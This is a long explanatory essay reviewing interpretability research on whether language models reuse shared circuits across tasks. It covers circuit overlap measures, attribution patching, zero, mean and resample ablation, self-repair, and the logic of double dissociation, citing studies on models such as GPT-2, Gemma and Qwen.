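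Merging two circuits can impair an ability that one of them had, which should not happen if circuits are self-contained modules. The reverse circuit alone reversed 96% of strings correctly, but its union with the swap circuit reversed only 45%, although the union contained every part of the reverse circuit. The extra active parts interfered, and the parts outside the union were fixed at their averages from the swap task. So these circuits behave partly like building blocks, but each also depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

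In an earlier study of small networks, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found little reuse. They learned masks over a network's weights instead of its activations. Their networks often used separate weights for different functions, but failed to reuse weights when the same function applied to different inputs, so a network that needs addition in two places may learn it twice.

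Later work adds clear cases of reuse in language models, but it doesn't overturn this result, partly because the studies measure reuse in different units. A single attention head in GPT-2 Medium contains about 262,000 weights, so two tasks can share the head while relying on different weights inside it. The tasks chosen for the later studies also all draw on material in the prompt, which attention heads are well suited to finding and moving. Comparing heads can't show whether a model reuses the weights behind an operation that it performs in its MLP blocks.

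### When overlap and performance disagree

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make the broadest comparison in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*. According to an influential but disputed view in neuroscience, the human brain has a language network that responds to both grammar and word meaning, but not to mathematics or reasoning about other people. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

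They used five formal tasks, which test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word ("one trult, two trults"). Five functional tasks required the model to do something with language: recall a capital city, keep track of which box holds which object, choose a year later than a given one, and solve the name and colour tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components that retained 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of all connections on average.

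They then compared every pair of circuits in two ways. One was Jaccard overlap. The other was cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than if the model had received a misleading prompt. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
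|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuit overlap does not point to a language network, because circuits for formal tasks share hardly more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks, although nearly all the overlaps are well above chance. Cross-task faithfulness, or how well one task's circuit performs another task, separates the two groups better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by this measure, all five formal tasks clustered together, apart from the functional ones. The division became clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

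The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is only 0.11, but each may perform much of the other's task if those 20 account for most of the performance on both tasks. If they share 60, their overlap is 0.43, but the first circuit may fail completely at the second task if it lacks one connection that the task requires. Something like this may explain the results for the reverse and swap circuits.

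Cross-task faithfulness is also an imperfect measure, because a circuit can score well partly by leaving out connections that work against the right answer. Even so, a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, far less than a common module would. In the version of the study published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, but that not every formal task needs all of them. That seems about right, since the tasks are as different as forming plurals and knowing that a rose is a flower.

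The name and colour tasks were again among the more similar pairs. Together with the task of tracking objects in boxes, they had an average overlap of 0.27. This is much lower than the 0.78 in GPT-2 Medium, but the gap is weak evidence on whether reuse declines with size, because the models differ in other ways and one figure is based on connections while the other is based on heads.

### The same task in two languages

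In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the Mary-and-John task in English and in Chinese. They recorded how often each head contributed substantially. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. Path patching and tests of individual heads showed that most of the important heads also had the same roles in both languages.

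A model can arrive at this algorithm without learning both languages. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same steps in GPT-2 small, which learned mainly from English, and in a Chinese model with the same architecture. Two separate networks share no units, so finding the same algorithm for two tasks does not show that the same parts perform both. The evidence for sharing in BLOOM is that the same heads perform the task in both languages.

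English marks the past tense on the verb ("walk", "walked") and Chinese does not, so tense is a good test of how far the two languages share a circuit. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B, another small multilingual model, on prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which stop before the final verb. Attention heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. Removing the last few MLP blocks reduced the share of prompts where the right verb was the top prediction from 58% to 18% in English, but only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese. The Chinese score was low to begin with, which weakens the comparison. Still, the model seems to copy the verb in the same way in both languages and to use additional components for the English past tense.

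In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a similar arrangement of learned features, rather than heads, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, while language-specific features helped produce the answer in the right language. This comes closer to showing a shared concept than most circuit comparisons do, because these features represent a meaning and not just a step in a task.

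### Parts that every task uses

Two circuits may also overlap because they share parts found in every circuit. A transformer has to combine pieces of words, keep track of positions and turn its final vector into a prediction for any task, so the parts that do this will appear in any comparison.

There is good evidence that such parts exist. In all five models that Hanna and colleagues examined, every MLP block belonged to every circuit, and almost all the connections common to all the tasks ran between MLP blocks. Even bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" had an average overlap of about 0.09 with language tasks in Llama 3, the one model where they tested this. In BLOOM, many of the heads that the English name task shared with its Chinese version were also active in the unrelated English task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these heads are generic. Head 0.1 in GPT-2 small may also be generic.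 Removing it did more damage to the three kinds of sequence, on average, than removing any other head in the table, but it has no step in the algorithm that Lan and colleagues propose.

Generic parts don't account for all of the sharing. When Hanna and colleagues left out the connections common to every task, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10. The correlation of 0.48 between unrelated tasks already includes whatever generic heads contribute, and the correlation between English and Chinese is well above that, at 0.72.

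The case for a common algorithm is stronger when researchers also show that a part does the same job in both tasks, as they did with the mover heads. But that job can be very general. When GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is", it uses seven mover heads to extract the city from its representation of the country, and Merullo and colleagues found four of them in the name and colour circuits too. These tasks share an operation that moves information to the end of a text and isn't specific to names, colours or capitals.

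## What can removing part of a network prove?

Every circuit contains some general-purpose parts, so overlap alone can't show whether two tasks rely on separate circuits. Researchers therefore also disable a circuit and see which tasks the network gets worse at. How modular the network looks depends on which units they disable and how they disable them.

### Choosing the units

The direct test of a unit is activation patching, which means swapping in its activation from a contrasting input and measuring the change in the output, as Merullo and colleagues did with attention heads. Testing every neuron of Gemma 2 2B this way on a thousand examples would take about 240 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a few runs per example. Han and colleagues score neuron i like this:

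attribution(i) = (z(i, original) − z(i, alternative)) × ∂L/∂z(i)

Here z is the neuron's activation on each input, and L is the output measure, such as the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The gradient, ∂L/∂z(i), is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation. If the two inputs are "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between them and this difference affects the choice between "are" and "is".

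A unit that is equally active on both inputs scores zero, however essential it is. Take the sums "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with invented numbers for two neurons:

| Neuron responds to | Activation on first sum | Activation on second sum | Gradient | Attribution | Estimated loss if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last digit | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The task being addition | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

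The addition neuron matters far more, but its activation doesn't change, so its score is 0 × 2 = 0. Exact activation patching would miss it too, because replacing a 5 with a 5 changes nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts that distinguish the two leaders, but not a part that represents that the answer is a country.

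This blind spot makes networks look more modular than they are. A neuron that is equally active on both inputs of every pair would be missing from all of Han and colleagues' circuits, even if every task depended on it, so the true overlap between domains may be higher than they measured. They got similar results whether they disabled the chosen neurons by replacing their activations or by setting them to zero, but the problem remains because they had already used the contrastive score to choose which neurons to test. Whole MLP blocks are harder to miss, since at least a few of their thousands of neurons will nearly always differ between two inputs. This is probably one reason circuits made of blocks overlap so much more.

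Attribution patching is also only an approximation, because it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. For a change δ in the activation, the exact effect is:

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The matrix H describes how the gradient changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the term with H causes most of the error and comes mainly from the layers after the unit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relation between estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the actual effects. Important units can also get scores near zero. According to *AtP* (2024), this happens when attention is so saturated that only a large change would have an effect, or when positive and negative effects cancel out.

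### Three ways to disable a unit

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. Replacement, also called resample ablation, copies the unit's activation from another input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail, and asked models to judge each statement. If a unit has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting it to v gives a dose of:

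dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 is the unit's normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the partner's signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, and its mean over the reference set is 8.

| Intervention | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean ablation (8) | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement (6 or 10) | −1 | −1 |
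| Zero ablation (0) | −4 | +4 |

Zero ablation doesn't silence this neuron. On both statements, it creates a signal for "false" that is four times the normal strength.

Zero ablation removes everything the unit contributes, including the part that never changes. It can therefore reveal the importance of the addition neuron, which swapping its value between two sums would miss. But later layers may never have received a zero from that unit during training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than the lost information. Zeroing a useful unit can even appear to help. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a Pythia-160M attention head that supported the right answer, and the right answer's score sometimes rose. The model rescales the residual stream before making its prediction, and removing the head made this step amplify the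 rest of the stream.

Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. The addition neuron therefore still signals addition if the set contains only addition problems, but loses most of that signal if the set contains ordinary text.

Replacing a component's activations with those from another input removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this method, with realistic inputs, because it keeps activations within their normal range. However, it also inserts information from the other input. For example, if someone replaces neurons' values for "keys" with their values for "key" and the model then answers "is", the model can still make verbs agree with nouns, but it is using the inserted singular noun.

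Ablation code can also disable the wrong component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined an existing program meant to remove one head by zeroing part of an attention block's output. The block has already mixed its heads together in that output, so the program removed a slice of all of them. In GPT-2 small, the five heads that seemed most important under this faulty ablation included none of the five that a correct ablation identified.

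### When other parts compensate

After an ablation, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Other heads did this when Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers. The three main name movers have eight known backups, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

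A part and its backup work like two switches wired so that either one turns on a light. Turning off just one leaves the light on, so testing each separately suggests that neither is needed. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They propose removing the main parts first, then measuring how much more each remaining part matters.

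Self-repair also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout led to self-repair because it might reward redundancy.

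Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads from models from several families. They measured it as the actual change in the right answer's score minus the change expected from the head's own output. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other parts have restored 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the expected drop. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step. They thought no single mechanism was likely to explain the rest.

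Ahmad and colleagues disagree. In their view, most of the parts that seem to respond were already working against the removed signal, and the ablation just releases them. They varied the dose to the one or two neurons that carry most of a true-or-false judgement, and measured how much other units supported the right verdict:

support(dose) = baseline + γ × dose

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that it supports the verdict less when the main signal is stronger. Of 81 units in four models, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 had slopes not reliably different from zero. The straight lines also predicted the results at doses left out of the fit.

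This changes what a small loss means. Suppose a head adds 3 points and a counterweight takes away 1 in response. Removing the head then lowers the total by 2 points, which correctly measures its net effect. No other part has taken over the head's job, as a true backup would. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is strong for their task, but it comes from one kind of judgement at a single token. They also tested the Mary-and-John circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, and the backup response grew as the heads' remaining contribution fell. This suggests that the response is gradual rather than all-or-nothing, but it doesn't show that the same explanation holds for every task.

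### The argument from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used damage to infer how the mind is divided. Han and colleagues draw the parallel themselves: damage to language regions in the left hemisphere can severely impair language and leave formal reasoning intact. A single case like this is weak evidence of separation, since one task may simply be more fragile than the other. A double dissociation rules out that explanation:

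1. Damage to X impairs task A and spares task B.
2. Damage to Y impairs task B and spares task A.
3. If A and B depended on the same parts in the same way, no damage could impair A more than B in one case and B more than A in the other.
4. Therefore A and B depend on separate parts.

The conclusion is too strong. The premises show that the tasks don't depend on exactly the same parts in the same way, but the tasks may still share most of their parts. Suppose tasks A and B each need 90 units and share 80 of them. Removing the ten units that only A needs impairs A and spares B, and removing the ten that only B needs does the reverse. The result is a perfect double dissociation, even though the two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 0.8.

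Self-repair can produce a double dissociation even when parts X and Y both serve tasks A and B. If the network has a backup for X only on task B, and a backup for Y only on task A, then removing X harms only A and removing Y harms only B.

David Plaut gave a well-known counterexample in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). His neural network read words by way of their meaning, using a direct pathway from spelling to meaning and a clean-up pathway that corrected errors in the meaning. Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway did the opposite. Yet every word used both pathways, so neither was a module for one kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, which made them easier for the clean-up pathway to restore but also more dependent on it. When Plaut repeated lesions of the same size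 in the same place, some impaired concrete words more and others impaired abstract words more, purely by chance.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the method on a system that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, even though these transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

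Defenders of the method have good replies to both cases. Plaut's two pathways did different jobs, so the dissociation revealed a real division of labour, though not one between abstract and concrete words. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reported in 1995 that networks without separate parts produced only single dissociations once they were large enough that no small group of connections dominated. Language models are very large, but size alone may not prevent such dominance. In Ahmad and colleagues' four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies argued in 2003 that double dissociation was never meant as a logical proof, and that separate mechanisms can still be the best explanation of it.

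The microprocessor result also depends on testing only three games. Other programs would probably fail without the supposed Donkey Kong transistor too, and tests of single operations, such as addition, would come closer to identifying its function. So the experiment is a stronger objection to naming a part after the task that fails without it than to lesion studies in general.

### What a sound test needs

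A researcher should compare the chosen units with random sets of the same size and type, preferably from the same layers. Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 small for a task that involved repeating a sequence of words, then tested them on new examples. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, compared with an average of 0.051 for random sets matched by layer, so the heads mattered for copying.

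To find out whether the heads mattered only for copying, the researcher also has to test other tasks. Removing Huang's five heads hurt copying by 0.139 more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The comparison task also needs a score that can fall after ablation. GPT-2 small got every arithmetic problem wrong before any heads were removed, so measuring accuracy would have made arithmetic look unharmed.

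The comparison tasks should include both related and unrelated ones. If removing an addition circuit spares a rhyming task, the circuit might still serve all of arithmetic. If removing it also harms subtraction, addition and subtraction may share an arithmetic operation, or the circuit may be necessary for every task. Only testing unrelated tasks can distinguish these two possibilities. The specificity gap averages over the comparison tasks, so it can change depending on which tasks are chosen, even when the network stays the same.

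More than one attribution method is necessary because different methods choose different units. One of Li and Subramani's two methods averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and the other changes how the gradient passes back through the model. For the same task, the neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.16. Agreement between the methods makes an error in the approximation less likely, but both multiply the gradient by the difference in activation between the inputs, so neither can find a unit that is equally active on both. Finding those units requires a search that doesn't start from a contrast between inputs, such as zeroing groups of units across the whole model.

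The researcher should also disable the units in more than one way. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with mean ablation, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 or more for neurons, so their main results don't depend on which method they used. If zeroing a unit harms two tasks but replacing its activation with its average harms only one, the unit may carry a constant signal that both tasks need and a varying signal that only one of them uses. If removing a unit does little harm, the researcher should look for backups and remove them too before calling the unit dispensable.

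## What else breaks when one task's circuit is removed?

Two studies from 2026 removed the circuits for a range of tasks and measured the damage to other tasks. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's attention heads and MLP blocks hurt a task about as much as removing its own. Han and colleagues found that disrupting the neurons behind one kind of reasoning had little effect on other kinds. Li and Subramani also repeated their test on neurons and found much more separation between tasks, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

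### Removing attention heads and MLP blocks

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B). They found each task's circuit from 1,000 examples, set every unit in it to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.

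The specificity gap is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For circuits made of components, the gap averaged 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 points with relevance patching, the two attribution methods used.

The average of 5.4 points combines a gap of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with a gap close to zero in the other three. Removing the circuits found by relevance patching did little more damage than removing random components. The difference was 11% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 56% for integrated gradients. So the gap for relevance patching may be small partly because those circuits weren't very important.

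The circuits from integrated gradients have a different problem, which is that they are very large. Removing one task's circuit from Gemma 2 2B switches off about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so it would be surprising if any task survived. Comparing this with the removal of random components isn't possible either, because a random set of the same size would have to come from outside the circuit, where only about four blocks remain. The circuits in Llama 3.2 3B are less extreme, but they still contain between 16 and 28 of its 28 blocks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and the Mary-and-John task were identical, so removing one was the same intervention as removing the other.

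Li and Subramani looked more closely at the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads, fewer than one in 200 of the model's heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attends to the digits in an addition problem and to the names in the Mary-and-John task. The third picks out the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These heads look like general-purpose parts, but Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

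They also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, counting only components that appeared in the circuit for every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually hurt the other tasks about as much as it hurt that task, or more.

Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so removing components can sometimes impair one task much more than the rest. Addition circuits also contained the most MLP blocks (all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B), so the components exclusive to addition may include blocks that the other tasks need less.

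### Removing neurons

Li and Subramani also built the circuits from neurons instead, using the same models, tasks and kind of ablation. The specificity gap rose to 29.4 points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with relevance patching, and it was at least 17 points in every model. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for those for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same collection of exams (overlap of 0.35 to 0.56).

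The separation was far from complete. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated between 26% and 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks.

The selected neurons also varied much more between examples, which left much less of a stable circuit to remove. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% of components under integrated gradients and 78% under relevance patching. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to recur in 85% of the examples instead of half, almost none qualified. A neuron circuit therefore contains neurons that many examples of a task share, but omits most of the neurons that matter for any one example.

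Circuits that Li and Subramani built from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B had the same problem. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, almost the same as for neuron circuits (29.7%), although they averaged only 226 features rather than 2,242 neurons. On average, 17% of an example's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9% of its neurons. Most of this difference came from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

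In the Mary-and-John task, removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which cut its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. A search for units that recur across a task's examples can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer.

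This contrast between components and neurons appeared with both attribution methods, even though the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The contrast is therefore more credible than any particular circuit.

### Disrupting one kind of reasoning

Han and colleagues compared groups of tasks rather than single tasks. They grouped the tasks into four domains that, according to neuroscientists, depend on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Researchers haven't tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner, so the grouping is partly a hypothesis.

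Han and colleagues tested each task's top 0.1% of neurons on the other tasks, using the six models, which had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For example, to test the addition neurons on sorting, they would give the model a list of numbers to sort in ascending order, but replace those neurons' activations with the values they have when the model is told to sort in descending order. If the model then gets the answer wrong, the neurons that matter for addition also carry information that sorting needs.

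They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The effect varied a lot between domains:

| Domain of the selected neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
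| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for the comparison in the table).

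The 25.9 points also overstate how much a model loses without these neurons, because the replacement activations favour the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5 32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average. The loss within a domain was then 1.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the domain, compared with 5.6 to 32.9 for replacement. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the separation between domains holds, but most of the 25.9 points comes from pushing the model towards the wrong answer rather than from removing what the neurons contribute.

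The overlaps of 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them fit the same pattern. Han and colleagues normalised these values only to draw a diagram. The figures here are raw Jaccard values, so they can fairly be compared with chance. But even within a domain, only about 23% of the neurons selected for one task are also selected for another.

### Could shared vocabulary explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. So the neurons might group by topic even if the model used the same neurons for every kind of reasoning.

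Han and colleagues first addressed this with GPT-2 small, which represents the meanings of many of these words but can't solve most of the problems. They scored a model as correct on a pair of problems only if it preferred the right answer to both, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. GPT-2 small was correct on 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of those in the three reasoning domains, because it tended to prefer the same answer to both problems.

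In GPT-2, overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. But most of GPT-2's difference came from the language tasks, and without them the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. So the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly in GPT-2, which could not perform them.

This is evidence against the idea that the method would find the same four domains in any network. It is weaker evidence about what creates them in the large models, because GPT-2 small differs from those models in much more than its ability to reason. It has 124 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the smallest of the six. The method also relies on the difference between a model's responses to two versions of a problem, so it would have little to detect in a model that barely distinguishes them.

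As a second control, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning, then compared those groups with the four domains. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Overlap between neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning, from a separate language model | 0.39 |
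| Average of standard word vectors | 0.36 |
| Shared words | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap recovered the domains much better than any measure of text similarity did. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap after adjusting for each kind of similarity. But the coefficient was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning (0.14) than after adjusting for shared words (0.38), so part of the grouping may reflect what the prompts are about.

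Format could also raise the overlap between the physical tasks, because seven of the nine use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case, and some neurons may handle that template. The arithmetic tasks are better evidence of sharing that doesn't depend on format, because they appear both in symbols and in words, and the two versions used many of the same neurons.

### Why the results differ

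The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect how modular a network looks:

| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Components, neurons and, in one model, features | Neurons |
| Share of MLP neurons removed | About 85% with component circuits and 1% with neuron circuits (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.1% |
| Comparison | A task's own circuit against other tasks' circuits | Other tasks in the domain against tasks outside it |
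| Main kind of ablation | Setting activations to zero | Replacing activations with values from another input |
| Model size | 2 to 4 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Tokens used to score a neuron | All of them | The last one before the answer |

The size of the unit has the clearest effect, because Li and Subramani varied it while keeping the models and tasks the same. Suppose a network has 26 MLP blocks of 9,216 neurons each, and two tasks each depend on ten neurons in every block, with none in common. Their neuron circuits have an overlap of 0, so removing one task's neurons leaves the other task intact. But both tasks need all 26 blocks, so their block circuits have an overlap of 1, and removing either circuit destroys both tasks. A specificity gap near zero for components is therefore very weak evidence about whether the tasks share neurons.

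Li and Subramani's experiment can't separate the effect of the unit's size from the effect of how much of the network is removed. A single MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains about 4% of the model's MLP neurons, which is more neurons than the average neuron circuit has. Separating the two effects would require comparing the removal of a few whole blocks with the removal of an equal number of neurons spread over all the blocks.

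Hanna and colleagues provide some evidence that tasks can be distinguished even when circuits are made of large units. Their formal and functional tasks separated by cross-task faithfulness with circuits of whole components. That measure keeps a circuit and corrupts the rest of the model, the reverse of removing the circuit, which may explain why they could see a difference. When every circuit contains all the MLP blocks, removing any circuit is catastrophic, but keeping one preserves those blocks, so the remaining components can still affect the result.

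Han and colleagues tested the share of the network removed more directly, by selecting more or fewer neurons in Qwen2.5 32B:

| Neurons selected | Loss within the domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

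Selecting more neurons makes the model look less modular by the ratio, which Han and colleagues emphasise, but more modular by a difference such as the specificity gap. The same trend could therefore be reported in opposite ways in the two studies. The difference can't keep growing, though, because removing all the neurons would ruin every task equally. In Li and Subramani's models, the specificity gap for neurons fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points when they selected circuits from the top 30% of neurons per example instead of the top 10%.

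The kind of ablation matters less for the direction of the results. With mean ablation, Li and Subramani got gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. But the kind of ablation affects the size of the losses, so the 25.9 points from replacement and the 29.4 points from zeroing aren't directly comparable.

The two studies also address different questions. Han and colleagues never tested a task on its own neurons, because the effect would have been trivial for their purpose, so their results can't show whether addition depends more on its own neurons than on those for multiplication. Li and Subramani tested too few related tasks to conclude much about domains, and their one closely related pair, the two sets of science questions, is also the only pair with substantial neuron overlap. The two findings are compatible because a task can have many neurons that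 unrelated tasks don't need and still share a good part of those neurons with related tasks.

The studies' results still differ when both use neurons. Removing another task's neurons lowered accuracy by more than a quarter on four tasks in Gemma 2 2B, but disrupting another domain's neurons lowered it by only 2.5 points in Han and colleagues' models. Selecting ten times as many neurons, a share close to Li and Subramani's, raised this loss to only 6.2 points in Qwen2.5 32B. Zeroing doesn't seem to explain the rest of the difference, because it did less damage than replacement in Qwen2.5 32B at the 0.1% threshold.

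Model size could be the explanation, since a larger model has more room to keep tasks apart. Li and Subramani mention this possibility, but neither study tests it properly. Han and colleagues' six models show no clear trend with size. The ratio of losses within domains to losses across domains was 6.1 in the smallest model and 8.5 in the largest, and it peaked at 12.3 in a model with 32 billion parameters. These results don't rule out a change between 4 and 24 billion parameters.

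The choice of tokens to score could matter as well. Han and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution only at the last token before the answer, so their method can miss neurons that contribute earlier, while the model processes the question. If different kinds of reasoning share those neurons, the selected sets would overlap less than the full circuits do. Li and Subramani added up contributions over the whole prompt. Nobody has tested how much this difference changes the result, so its effect, like that of model size, is a conjecture.

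### From domains to concepts

Han and colleagues' results suggest that separating a domain like formal reasoning from social reasoning often won't separate the many concepts within it. Disrupting one task's neurons hurt other tasks in the same domain about ten times as much as it hurt tasks in other domains. Someone who wanted to remove multiplication but keep addition would need to worry about the larger effect within the domain.

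Earlier evidence from vision networks also concerns broad categories. According to Han and colleagues, Dobs and others (2022) trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks split into two distinct subnetworks on their own. Dobs and others also trained separate networks on each task, according to *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words. The face-trained network was worse at recognising objects than the object-trained network, and vice versa. This suggests that the networks trained on both tasks split because features that are good for one task are less good for the other.

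Networks can develop such specialised units without learning category names. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained only to tell views of different images apart. Some of its units came to respond selectively to faces and others to scenes, and disabling each group impaired recognition in a different way. But faces and scenes look very different, so we can't infer from this whether a network would separate two kinds of face.

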